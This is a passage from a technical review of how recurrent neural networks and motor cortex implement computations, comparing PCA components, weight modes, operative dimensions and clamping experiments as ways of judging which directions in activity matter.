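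On Yelp, the most flexible word-count model closes about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. Some of this gain may come from extra capacity, because the model has about six weights per vocabulary word instead of one. Extra capacity is a less likely explanation for the gain from the simplest modifier model, which adds only 800 parameters to a bag of words with a 90,000-word vocabulary and still closes just over half of the gap. On IMDB, the best word-count model beats the GRU but not the LSTM.

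The ungated network did slightly worse than the bag of words on Yelp, and shuffling the words did not reduce its accuracy. It also had no clear modifier subspace. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect this is because such networks are hard to train, since in theory they could implement the same mechanism. The LSTM had a modifier subspace much like the GRU's, so the result holds for more than one gated architecture, although the detailed removal tests used only a single trained GRU.

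### Saddle points between memories

The effect of "not" lasts for a few words, but other networks have to switch between states that last indefinitely. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a network of 1,000 units to store three independent bits. A brief pulse of 1 or −1 on one of three input channels sets the corresponding bit. The network must hold that value until the next pulse on the same channel, regardless of pulses on the other two.

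They then looked for fixed points by minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{dh}{dt}\right\|^2$$

which is zero only where the state does not move. Starting from 600 states that the network passed through while switching, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable and correspond to the eight possible memories. Two have four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 are saddle points with one unstable direction. Near such a point, the state approaches along 999 directions and leaves along the remaining one, ending up in a different memory depending on which way it leaves.

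Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2$$

It has stable points at $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and a saddle point at the origin. The Jacobian at the saddle has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. A small displacement along the unstable direction grows tenfold in about 6.3 units of time, while a displacement along the stable direction shrinks to about 0.02% of its size. If the state is very near the saddle, a tiny push can determine which stable point it reaches, whereas the same push near one of the stable points would fade.

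To check that the large network uses its saddles, Sussillo and Barak picked one transition and varied the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the other memory. The trained network thus has sensitive regions that its state may pass through only briefly during a switch.

The first three PCs show the eight memories and the paths between them, but the pulses push the state in other dimensions. Sussillo and Barak had to plot the third PC against the input direction to show how a pulse triggers a transition. They do not report how much variance lies along the input directions or along the unstable directions of the saddles. The two amounts probably differ, because the unstable directions lead from one memory to another and so should overlap with the PCs that separate the memories, while activity along the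 input directions is brief.

A constant input can also switch a network's dynamics for a whole trial. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. Each input level creates its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues at that point closely predict the frequency, even though the network's state circles far from it.

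### Context signals in evidence integration

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used a constant input to set which of two signals determined a network's output. They had trained monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The network receives noisy motion and colour signals, and the constant input indicates the context. It must output 1 or −1 according to the relevant signal. Both signals enter the network at full strength in both contexts.

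The trained network has one line attractor in the motion context and another in the colour context. The two lines are separated along a context direction, and only one exists at a time. In either context, the network state's position along the line stores the accumulated evidence.

The network selects the relevant evidence while the state relaxes back to the line. A brief input pulse $i$ pushes the state off the line, and after the state has returned, its displacement along the line is

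$$s^\top i$$

The selection vector $s$ is the left eigenvector of the recurrent Jacobian that belongs to the line attractor. It is scaled so that a push of 1 along the line has a lasting effect of 1. The selection vector generally does not point along the line, so the distance an input immediately moves the state along the line can be very different from the input's lasting effect.

For example, suppose the line points along $(1,0,0)$, a motion pulse is $(1,1,0)$, and a colour pulse is $(1,0,1)$. Both pulses immediately move the state by 1 along the line. Let the selection vector be $(1,1,-1)$ in the motion context and $(1,-1,1)$ in the colour context.

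| | Immediate movement along the line | Lasting effect in the motion context | Lasting effect in the colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion pulse | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour pulse | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, but Mante and colleagues found the same pattern in the trained network. Relaxation increased the movement along the line caused by the relevant pulse and reversed the movement caused by the irrelevant one. The context input moves the state to a region where the nonlinear units respond differently, which changes the recurrent Jacobian and so rotates the selection vector.

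The search that found "not" and "extremely" compared the immediate effects of inputs, so it could miss a switch whose effect appears only after several steps of recurrent activity. A test for such switches would have to let the network run for several steps after each input before comparing the outputs.

The monkey recordings also show that the size of a signal does not determine its effect. In the colour context, where motion was irrelevant, strong motion moved the neural activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion did in the motion context, where it was relevant. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices, while the moderate motion had a large one.

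Mante and colleagues do not report the share of the network's variance along the context direction. For the monkeys, they plot the shares of variance along the context, motion, colour and choice directions over time. But before estimating these directions, they reduced the recordings to the first 12 PCs to remove noise, so any part of the context signal outside those components would be missing.

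Even with the full activity, it can be hard to tell how a context signal acts. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the Selection Mechanisms in Context-Dependent Computation through Low-Rank Neural Network Modeling*, divide the difference in an input's lasting effect between the relevant and the irrelevant context into two parts:

$$\Delta(s^\top i) = \bar{s}^\top \Delta i + \Delta s^\top \bar{i}$$

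The bars denote averages over the two contexts. In the first part, context changes the pattern of activity that the input produces. Zhang and colleagues measure this pattern after the units' nonlinear function, so it can change even if the input weights do not. In the second part, context changes the selection vector. Networks they trained with rank-one recurrent weights solved a similar task entirely through the first part, while a rank-three network they built by hand used only the second. Plots of average activity along the choice and input directions can look similar for both mechanisms. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found the same ambiguity in prefrontal recordings from monkeys, which were fitted equally well by a model with context-dependent recurrent dynamics and one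 with subtle contextual changes in the inputs.

### Pooling contexts changes the variance

When PCA is run on activity from a single context, a constant context signal contributes no variance, however strong it is, because PCA subtracts the average state.

Suppose the average states in two contexts differ by 3 along the context direction, and activity in all other directions has a total variance of 4 in both contexts. The variance along the context direction then depends only on how many trials the researcher includes from each context.

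| Trials from the second context | Variance along the context direction | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 10% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 36% |

The network and the effect of switching the context signal are the same in all three rows. Pooling rooms similarly raised the place-cell network's number of components from four to about twenty.

The missing offset also matters when a researcher uses the PCs to reduce the network. Rebuilding each state as the average plus its activity along the retained components keeps the offset. If the researcher instead projects the raw state onto those components, the part of the average that lies outside them is lost. In a recording from one context, this projection could delete the signal that determines which evidence the network uses, even though the reported explained variance would be the same for both methods.

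### Rule inputs in networks with many tasks

The same issue arises on a larger scale in networks that switch between many tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 tasks, with a constant rule input to identify the current one. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and later respond in that direction, while in another it had to respond in the opposite direction.

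They trained a network on just these two tasks, then gradually changed the rule input from one task's to the other's and located the fixed points at each step. While the stimulus was on, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. As the rule input changed, the unstable point moved, so the same stimulus could send the state to a different stable point. After that, the network stored the required response on the same ring of fixed points in both tasks. The rule input could thus reverse the response by moving the fixed points slightly, without a separate memory for each task.

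Other pairs of tasks in the 15-task networks shared less. For one pair, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location partway through the change of rule, and the dynamics around it changed from stable to unstable or the reverse. Driscoll and colleagues note that a different path between the two rule inputs might connect the fixed points smoothly.

They also tested how much a rule input can do on its own. After training networks on 14 tasks, they froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input for the fifteenth, which required opposite responses after a delay. This input is a vector with one number per unit, 256 in the networks they examined. The networks learned the task, and learned it about as quickly after training on only two earlier tasks, as long as one required opposite responses and the other required memory. If none of the earlier tasks required opposite responses,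 learning was slow and unreliable. Some tasks that needed dynamics unlike any the network already had, such as judging whether two stimuli matched, were also harder to learn this way. A constant input can therefore be enough to switch a network to a new task, but mainly by reusing existing dynamics.

Driscoll and colleagues do not report the share of variance along the rule directions. Their main measure of a unit's involvement in a task was its variance across stimuli within one period of that task. A constant offset from the rule input adds nothing to this variance, so the measure could not show that share. To compare two tasks in one plot, they used two PCs from one task and added an axis connecting the states that the two rules produce before the stimulus arrives.

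Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, describe a switch that lies outside the hidden state altogether. They built their networks by formula instead of training them. Each task contributes its own low-rank part to the recurrent weights:

$$W = \sum_{\mu} D_\mu \sum_r m_{\mu r}\, n_{\mu r}^\top$$

$D_\mu$ sets the strength of task $\mu$. All tasks share the same units, so strong activity in one task pushes many units onto the flat part of their response curve and suppresses the other tasks. With fixed weights, one task always dominates, unless there are very many tasks, in which case none does and the activity fluctuates chaotically. A modest increase in $D_\mu$ is enough to select task $\mu$.

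$D_\mu$ is a property of the weights, so no principal component can contain this switch. The switch therefore has no share of the variance, although it largely determines which directions carry the variance. When a task is selected, activity along its directions grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of units, while activity along the other tasks' directions stays small. In a network of 1,000 units, the variance along the selected task's directions would rise by a factor on the order of 1,000. Directions that look negligible during one task can therefore be the leading components during the next.

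The participation ratio changes in a similar way. While one task is selected and there are no chaotic fluctuations, the ratio depends only on that task's dynamics. If the network performs many tasks in turn, the ratio approaches the number of tasks times the number of dimensions per task, which would be about 300 for 150 two-dimensional tasks.

In these constructed networks, adding input along a task's own directions did not select that task. This seems to conflict with Driscoll and colleagues' results, and reviewers for *eLife* also asked whether inputs could switch tasks. The difference probably comes from the weights. Marschall and colleagues drew theirs from a single normal distribution, so an added input reduces responsiveness equally for all tasks. They suggest that in trained networks, a constant rule input might move different groups of units to different parts of their response curves,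 strengthening the effective connections for some tasks and weakening them for others. If so, the rule direction would act much like a change in $D_\mu$, and comparing recurrent Jacobians under different rules should reveal this effect even when the rule direction has no variance within any one task.

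## What fails when directions or weights are removed

The researchers who found the directions for "not" and "extremely" knew roughly what they were looking for. A more general approach is to rank all directions, or all pieces of the weight matrix, then keep fewer and fewer of the top-ranked ones until the network fails. The number a network needs depends heavily on the ranking. Some networks of 100 units needed nearly 90 pieces of their weight matrix under one ranking but about 15 under another.

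### Keeping the largest weight modes

Krause and colleagues trained 20 of their 100-unit networks on each of two tasks described earlier: integrating whichever of two signals a context input selects, and producing a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. In both tasks, fewer than ten principal components explained more than 95% of the activity variance. The same was true before training, so training did not cause the low count.

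The variance of the weights, by contrast, fell off slowly from one mode to the next and changed little during training. The rate of this decline depended mainly on the rank of the initial random matrix.

Krause and colleagues then replaced the weight matrix $W$ with the sum of only its largest modes $s_i\, a_i b_i^\top$. They counted performance as restored once the error fell to four times that of the intact network. Even by this lenient standard, their example networks needed 88 modes for context-dependent integration and 86 for sine waves.

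The error also did not fall steadily as modes were added back. In one integration network, 60 modes were enough to reach the correct end point for both choices in the first context. With mode 61 added, the network ended at the same point whichever choice was correct. Mode 61 noticeably changed the recurrent dynamics only in the region that the state crosses at the start of a trial. This change sent half of these trials toward the wrong end point, and the later dynamics did not correct them.

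The intact network contains mode 61 and works, so the mode is not harmful in itself. Its effect depends on which other modes are present. A test that adds or removes one mode therefore measures that mode's importance only for the particular set of modes that remain.

### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues concluded that a direction should be judged by its effect on the network's motion at states the network actually visits. Suppose one removes a direction $d$ from everything the recurrent weights write:

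$$\hat W = W - d\,d^\top W$$

The recurrent weights can then no longer push the state along $d$. If the hidden state is $h$ and the squashed activity is $r = \tanh(h)$, the removal moves the next state by a distance of

$$\Delta f = 0.1\,|d^\top W r|$$

The vector $Wr$ is the recurrent drive, the total input that the units receive from one another. $\Delta f$ is largest when $d$ points along $Wr$ and zero when $d$ is perpendicular to it. Each state therefore has exactly one local operative dimension, the direction of $Wr$.

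To combine these into a set for the whole task, Krause and colleagues chose 120 states, spaced evenly in time along the average trajectories for eight types of trial. They multiplied each local direction by its $\Delta f$ and collected the results as the columns of a matrix. A unit vector along $Wr$ multiplied by $\Delta f$ is just $0.1\,Wr$, so the matrix is

$$L = 0.1\,\big[\,W r_1,\; W r_2,\; \dots,\; W r_{120}\,\big]$$

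The operative dimensions $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the left singular vectors of $L$. They are the same directions that PCA on the recurrent drive gives when the mean is not subtracted. The method therefore ranks each direction by the mean square of the drive's component along it, averaged over task trajectories, and uses neither the readout nor the network's error.

The reduced weight matrix, $\sum_{i\le k} q_i q_i^\top W$, keeps only the recurrent weights' output along the first $k$ of these directions. Performance was restored with 15 directions for integration and 29 for sine waves. A 200-unit network that classified handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time needed more than 175 weight modes but only 58 operative dimensions.

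Low-dimensional activity alone explains much of why the networks need so few operative dimensions. The drive $Wr$ is a linear function of $r$, so if $r$ stays within ten dimensions, $Wr$ also spans at most ten, however training changed $W$. Networks trained to produce up to five sine waves at once had higher-dimensional activity and needed more operative dimensions.

These results are evidence against ranking directions by their share of the variance in the weights. They are much weaker evidence against ranking by variance in the activity, because the operative ranking is itself close to a variance ranking. Krause and colleagues also rebuilt the weights from the principal components of the activity, which took more dimensions than the operative method. One likely reason is that external inputs drive part of the activity. The operative dimensions for the output of the weights are nearly at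 right angles to the input directions, whereas PCA on the activity has to use some components to capture those input directions.

A second version of the method brings in influence more directly. It removes $d$ from what the recurrent weights read, replacing $W$ with $W - W d\,d^\top$, and the next state then moves by

$$\Delta f = 0.1\,\|W d\|\,|d^\top r|$$

The score now multiplies the activity along $d$ by how strongly the weights pass it on. A unit with a squashed activity of 0.9 and outgoing weights of total length 0.1 scores 0.09. A unit with an activity of only 0.1 but outgoing weights of length 2 scores 0.2, more than twice as much. With this score, integration took 27 directions and sine waves took 41.

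Both versions measure effects only one step ahead and then combine states by squared size, so a weak drive at a decisive moment can still rank low. The integration networks show signs of this, since keeping only the first few operative dimensions often made performance worse than removing the recurrent weights' output. This happened because those directions mostly matter for states late in the trial and do not sustain the dynamics the network needs early on, which is also when the network with 61 weight modes went wrong.

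### A network that has to find a reward

The tasks above have a fixed set of conditions. In the task Hawes and Nolan chose, small errors add up and the inputs can change in ways the network did not meet in training. Their agent moves along a track 200 units long and has to stop in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses whether to stop or advance, and each advance is a random distance. On half the trials, a cue signals when the agent has reached the zone, but on the rest it has to work out its position by adding up its speed over time.

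The main network has 512 recurrent ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Four feedforward layers turn their activity into a decision to stop or go. After reinforcement learning, the first two principal components traced a loop whose points corresponded to places on the track, and the third mostly carried speed. The network also found the reward on uncued trials when Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds, so it was not simply counting time steps.

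They then clamped components while the network ran. At every step, they replaced the hidden state with

$$h' = \bar h + \sum_{k \in K} v_k v_k^\top (h - \bar h)$$

where $K$ is the set of components left free. Activity along every other component stays at its average. Both the output layers and the next recurrent step receive $h'$ instead of $h$, so an error can build up over the trial.

With only the first four components free to vary, the network still tracked its location but behaved less accurately. It needed 15 components to collect more than 99% of the rewards at the speeds it had trained on, and more than 35 at new speeds. Components between the fifteenth and the thirty-fifth would therefore look unnecessary in any test that used only the training speeds.

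Clamping single components had more uneven effects. Components 1, 2 and 4 were necessary both for performance and for reading out the location. Component 3 mattered only when the speeds differed from those in training. Component 6 accounted for 4.1% of the variance, and clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%, although the location remained easy to decode from the activity. Component 6 therefore probably contributes something other than the memory of location, but the experiment does not identify what.

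Component 6's 4.1% share of the variance is small next to the leading components but about 20 times the average for 512 directions. A plot of the first two or three components would leave it out, but an analysis that kept 95% of the variance might well include it. It is also not known whether activity along component 6 is weak throughout or concentrated at certain moments, so the direction has low variance but may not be rarely used. There is no result for component 5 because the simulation failed when Hawes and Nolan clamped it.

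As a check, they compared the clamped activity with normal activity. With component 6 clamped, the trajectory stayed on the usual loop, and the units stayed within their usual ranges. Multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 pushed the activity far from the loop and reduced the reward to 12.8%. A general breakdown is therefore a less likely explanation for the effect of component 6. The effect could still come from an unusual combination of individually normal values, as it could in most interventions of this kind.

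The leading components also had a large influence on where the agent stopped. When Hawes and Nolan held components 1 and 2 at values corresponding to a place far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they held them at values for the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere on the track. Holding the components fixed affected cued trials too, so the cue did not simply override the network's internal estimate of the agent's position.

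However, a large weight in a leading principal component was a poor guide to a unit's importance. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the preferred stopping place moved. They could shift the stopping place predictably by scaling the activity of eight units chosen by this measure, fewer than 2% of the total. When they chose units by their weight in a principal component instead, they needed larger groups.

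### Weak weight modes and speed errors

Hawes and Nolan also removed weight modes, starting with the weakest. The recurrent matrix had full rank, but its first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest. The output patterns of these two modes closely matched the first two principal components, so the modes are natural candidates for storing location.

| Modes kept, of 512 | Speeds | Result |
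|---|---|---|
| 5 | Training | Over 75% of rewards, with extra stops after the zone |
| 224 or more | Training | Over 99% of rewards |
| 128 | Half | No rewards on uncued trials |
| 8 | Double | More uncued reward than at training speeds, but first stops too early |
| More than 128 | Double | First stops about as accurate as in the intact network |

At double speed, the network with eight modes seemed to improve when judged by rewards alone, but its estimate of position was wrong in a consistent direction.

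To see what the weak modes do, Hawes and Nolan ran the agent at a constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. In the intact network, activity along the first two modes immediately overshot or undershot the value for the agent's true position, depending on where the agent was on the track. The network makes this error whenever the speed changes and corrects it one step later.

When Hawes and Nolan kept only the first two modes for the correcting step, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced it, but matching the intact network's error required more than 224 modes. They conclude that the leading modes maintain the location estimate, while many weak modes supply corrections that depend on both speed and location. At the average training speed there is little to correct, which would explain why removing weak modes did the most damage at new speeds.

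How the weak modes act within that one step is less obvious than it sounds. The patterns $a_i$ that the modes write are at right angles to one another, so the recurrent input along the first pattern is

$$a_1^\top W h = s_1\, b_1^\top h$$

No other mode appears on the right-hand side, so deleting modes 3 to 512 leaves the input along the first two patterns unchanged. The effect on the activity along those patterns must come from the ReLU.

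For example, suppose a network has two units and its first mode writes along the pattern $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. If that mode alone sends the input $(1, 1)$, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged, and the activity along the pattern is 1.41. If a weaker mode adds $(2, -2)$, which is at right angles to the pattern, the total input becomes $(3, -1)$. The ReLU turns this into $(3, 0)$, and the activity along the first pattern rises to 2.12. Weak modes can therefore correct the location estimate by changing which units fall below zero. A linear analysis of the same weights would show no effect at this step.

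Over two or more steps, activity that later modes have written can also feed directly into the first two. The strength of this connection from pattern $j$ to pattern 1 is $a_1^\top W a_j$, or $s_1 b_1^\top a_j$. At half speed, removing these connections onto mode 1 or mode 2 soon reduced the uncued reward to zero, while removing connections onto later modes left it above 99%. Removing the connection from mode 1 or mode 2 to itself also reduced it to zero. By the formula, the connections onto mode 1 are part of $b_1$, the pattern that mode 1 reads, so this experiment altered a strong mode rather than deleting the weak ones. It supports the more general point that the location estimate depends on activity outside the two patterns that represent it.

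### More networks and a second task

Most of these figures come from one representative network. Hawes and Nolan tried 54 combinations of network size, unit type and number of extra layers, with three random seeds each, and repeated the clamping in the 92 networks that had learned the task. They report similar effects overall. The role of component 6 probably varies between networks, since the order of the smaller components can easily differ.

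They also trained one network on a two-dimensional version of the task, in which the agent moves through a maze in any of eight directions and a context signal indicates which zone holds the reward. The first two principal components explained 66% of the variance. The agent earned the maximum reward with 16 weight modes on cued trials and with 64 on uncued trials. But with 64 modes it still took inefficient routes, and the location was harder to decode than in the intact network. After a one-step change of speed, errors along the first mode stayed below 0.2 units in the intact network but exceeded 1.0 in the network with two modes. The error correction therefore also occurred in the maze, although the reward depended less on high rank there than on the straight track.

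### Why 15 components can suffice when 224 modes do not

At training speeds, the straight-track network needed 15 activity components for 99% of the rewards but 224 weight modes. The two numbers look inconsistent until one writes out what clamping does to the recurrent input. With $P = \sum_{k\le 15} v_k v_k^\top$, the next step receives

$$W h' = W P\, h + W (I-P)\, \bar h$$

The second term is constant. The first uses the matrix $WP$, whose rank is at most 15. The clamped network is therefore equivalent to one with a recurrent matrix of rank at most 15 and an adjusted constant input, and it collects over 99% of the rewards.

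Hawes and Nolan state in their title that high-rank connectivity supports precision and generalisation. That holds for matrices built by keeping the largest singular values. It does not mean that the task itself requires a high-rank matrix. Written in terms of the original modes, the low-rank replacement is

$$W P = \sum_i s_i\, a_i\, (P b_i)^\top$$

and the sum still runs over all 512 of them. Weak modes can contribute to the behaviour through the part of $b_i$ that overlaps with the network's usual activity, even though the resulting matrix has low rank. Cutting off the sum after the first few modes discards those contributions, whereas multiplying by $P$ keeps them.

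On this reading, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the network needs a large share of the modes when they are ranked by singular value, but about 15 directions under familiar conditions when they are ranked by activity or the drive it produces. Krause and colleagues describe much of the trained connectivity as functionally irrelevant, while Hawes and Nolan warn against treating it as residual complexity. The parts of the weights that act on unvisited states have no effect until a change in inputs leads the network to visit those states.

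### Recurrent policies in mazes

The clearest report that discarded directions did not matter is Li, Wu and colleagues' *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026). They trained agents to find a goal in random mazes on a 10-by-10 grid while seeing only the nine squares around them. Each agent attempts the same maze repeatedly, carrying its hidden state from one attempt to the next. After some exploration, it settles on a route, and its hidden state repeats the same closed loop on every attempt.

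Li and colleagues looked for directions in the hidden state that correspond to the route. They described each route as a map that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it. Canonical correlation analysis then finds a direction $u$ in the hidden states and a direction $v$ in the maps for which the two projections are as strongly correlated as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{u,v} \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{XY}\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_{XX}\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_{YY}\, v}}$$

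$\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the hidden states, $\Sigma_{YY}$ is the covariance of the maps, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between them. The remaining pairs are ordered by decreasing correlation. In trained agents, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7.

To test whether these directions matter, Li and colleagues transplanted the hidden state of an agent that had already learned a maze into an agent at the start of an attempt. Most agents without the transplant needed around 250 steps to settle on the best route, while agents with it needed around 50. The figure stayed at about 50 when they kept only the most correlated dimensions and filled the others with random values. When they randomised the most correlated dimensions and kept the others, it returned to about 250. They call the uncorrelated dimensions "causally irrelevant for this task".

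This is good evidence that the memory of the maze is stored in the correlated dimensions, but weaker evidence about low-variance directions. The formula divides by the variance along $u$, so a weakly active direction can rank first if it follows the route closely, and the dimensions found irrelevant can be strongly active. Li and colleagues also applied PCA to the hidden states before this step, which removed the lowest-variance components from the comparison.

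They also intervened only once, at the beginning of an attempt. In the trained agents, small disturbances of the state fade, so the network may quickly replace random values in many directions with useful ones. The test shows that the agent did not need the right values in those directions at the start. Finding out whether it uses them while it moves would require clamping them throughout the attempt, as in the reward task. The experiment covered one type of network in one kind of maze, and occasional failures might not be visible in a histogram of settling times.

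### Four directions that redirect a world model

A second apparent counterexample involves adding activity instead of removing it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies a world model, a network that learns to simulate its environment. This one is a recurrent network with a 192-dimensional hidden state that predicts how two discs move and collide. Liu and Chen asked how few directions they had to change to make the network predict what would happen if one disc had a different velocity.

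In each of 1,024 situations, the network ran once with the true velocity and once with an altered one, and the first hidden state was subtracted from the second. The leading singular vectors of these differences gave the candidate directions. A linear formula, fitted on the same situations, used the current motion and the requested change to calculate how much to add along each direction. After a single addition to the hidden state, the network ran for 12 steps without further input.

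One or two directions were not enough, and four were the fewest that met the criteria Liu and Chen had set in advance. With four directions, two of three newly trained networks passed both in test cases without collisions and in those where the change affected a collision. In the third network, 71% of the cases without collisions succeeded, short of the required 80%. Random changes of the same size failed in all three networks. The same directions and formula also worked for changing both velocity components of one disc at once.

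The rank of four matches the number of quantities a request can change, two velocity components for each of two discs. The small rank is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence about the rest of the hidden state. When the addition was made, the other 188 dimensions still held their normal values, and the network could use and change all 192 afterwards. The experiment shows that four directions are enough to request a new prediction, but testing whether they are enough to compute it would require removing the others.

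Liu and Chen's own measurements suggest that the computation uses more. They fitted linear approximations to the network's updates near the starting state and found that 97–98% of the strength of the effect left the four directions after one step. In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same researchers followed the added activity through the network's later steps. If the columns of $U_0$ are the four original directions and $J_0, J_1, \dots$ are the recurrent Jacobians along the unaltered path, small changes should lie after $k$ steps in the span of

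$$U_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, U_0$$

They compared how much of the actual change lay in the original directions and in these moving ones, as a share of its squared length:

| | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the four original directions | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| In the four moving directions | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

Projecting the state onto the original four directions would therefore delete most of the change after one step, even though four suitable directions can describe it at any given moment. When Chen and Liu restarted the network from the change predicted by the Jacobians, the network kept most of the benefit of the original intervention. They found similar behaviour in an LSTM, using six directions.

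The moving directions depend on the path through state space, so they differ between situations. PCA pools all the situations, so it may need many fixed components to cover activity that looks four-dimensional along any one path. Chen and Liu say they have not found a four-dimensional system that can run on its own.

Liu and Chen also tried to change a disc's position instead of its velocity, and failed. The intended intervention met the basic accuracy criterion in all three networks tested, but so did a random change and no change at all. This failure is useful for judging other experiments because the intervention would have looked successful without those two comparisons.

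### Comparing the removals

The studies differ in what they ranked as well as in what they removed, so their counts are not directly comparable.

| Network | Basis of the ranking | Number kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context integration, 100 units | Variance in the weights | 88 modes | Performance restored |
| Context integration, 100 units | Recurrent drive on task trajectories | 15 directions | Performance restored |
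| Reward track, 512 units | Variance in the weights | 224 modes | 99% of rewards at training speeds |
| Reward track, 512 units | Variance in the activity | 15 components | 99% of rewards at training speeds |
| Reward track, 512 units | Variance in the activity | More than 35 components | 99% of rewards at new speeds |
| Maze policy | Correlation with the route | Most correlated dimensions | Memory of the maze preserved |
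| World model, 192 dimensions | Difference between altered and normal states | 4 directions, nothing removed | Prediction redirected |

Only the reward-track study removed activity in order of its variance, so it is the most direct evidence here on whether small components matter. The conclusion depends on how many components count as small. Almost 500 of the 512 components were unnecessary for the reward at familiar speeds, but the largest two or three were far from enough.

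The interventions also cut different connections. If a direction is removed from the output of the recurrent weights, an external input can still produce activity along it, and the other units can still respond to that activity. If the direction is removed from the input to the recurrent weights, the activity no longer affects the units through those weights, but it still reaches the readout. Clamping prevents the activity from influencing either the units or the readout. A direction that mainly passes an input to the output could therefore keep doing so after either change to the weights, but not under clamping.

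Removing a direction can also be harmless because another direction carries the same information. Suppose two directions carry the same switch, and later units respond if either is on. Clamping one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but clamping both would disable the switch. Keeping a growing set of components, as Hawes and Nolan did alongside their single clamps, can reveal such a pair because some of the sets leave out both directions. Although 15 operative dimensions are enough to do the task, the intact network may still use the other 85.

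### Directions chosen on one set of inputs

Operative dimensions have not yet been tested in the way that revealed the role of component 3 in the navigation network. For the integration and sine-wave tasks, Krause and colleagues evaluated the reduced networks on the same input conditions as in training, with new noise. By construction, the directions reproduce the dynamics only at the sampled states. When Krause and colleagues sampled random states instead of states along the task trajectories, networks reduced to the same number of directions performed much worse.

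One failure did occur on inputs that the sampling had left out. Directions computed only from trials in one context worked poorly in the other. Directions computed only from trials that ended in one choice worked comparatively well for the other choice. This fits the earlier account of these networks, in which each context has its own line attractor, shared by both choices.

The first few operative dimensions preserved the slow mode of the linearised dynamics, which stores the accumulated evidence, but recovering the fast-decaying modes required the full weight matrix. The network could evidently perform the integration task without an exact copy of those modes, but other tasks may depend on them. In the review-judging network, a fast-decaying mode carried the effect of "extremely", so a reduction that preserved only the running total would lose that effect.

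The navigation network would suit the missing test. One could compute its operative dimensions from states visited at the training speeds, keep the smallest set that preserves the reward, and then halve and double the speeds without changing the set. If performance fell, one could add states from the new speeds to the sample, recompute the dimensions, and again find the smallest set that preserves the reward. If a small set then worked at every speed, the first sample would have been too narrow. If the number of dimensions needed rose towards 224, the error correction would need high-rank weights however one chose the directions.

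## Small signals in recordings from motor cortex

Brain recordings are relevant because neuroscientists apply the same reduction methods to brains as to trained networks. But recordings can't test a direction's influence as directly as the reward-track experiment did, since nobody can clamp a principal component of a monkey's brain throughout a movement. Motor cortex, the brain area most responsible for skilled voluntary movement, is especially useful because its output goes to the muscles, which researchers can record separately. They can then check how much of the cortical activity resembles that output.

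### Output-null and output-potent directions

Suppose two neurons drive one muscle, and the drive to the muscle is the sum of their firing rates, $m = r_1 + r_2$.

| State | Neuron 1 (spikes/s) | Neuron 2 (spikes/s) | Drive to the muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preparing to reach left | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Preparing to reach right | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Moving | 13 | 13 | 26 |

If one neuron's firing rate rises by as much as the other's falls, the muscle receives the same drive. Neuroscientists call the direction of this change, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, output-null. They call $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ output-potent because activity along it changes the drive. In a trained network, output-null directions correspond to the readout's null space, and the output-potent direction corresponds to the readout direction.

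The distinction helps explain why motor cortex is active well before a movement while the muscles stay still. Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2014 that when monkeys were preparing to reach, this activity lay mostly in output-null directions. They estimated these directions by regressing muscle activity on cortical activity.

Preparation can still shape the movement that follows. Churchland compares the prepared state to the initial position and velocity of a moving object in *Motor Networks* (2024), a commentary on simulations by Schimel, Kao and Hennequin. A trigger then changes the network's dynamics, which turn the prepared state into commands. In the simulations, a network controlled an arm reaching for one of eight targets and could receive its instructions before or during the reach. The researchers penalised slow, premature and inaccurate reaches, as well as large or rapidly changing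 inputs. The total penalty was lowest when instructions came early, and preparation was strongest in networks whose output-null directions strongly influenced later output.

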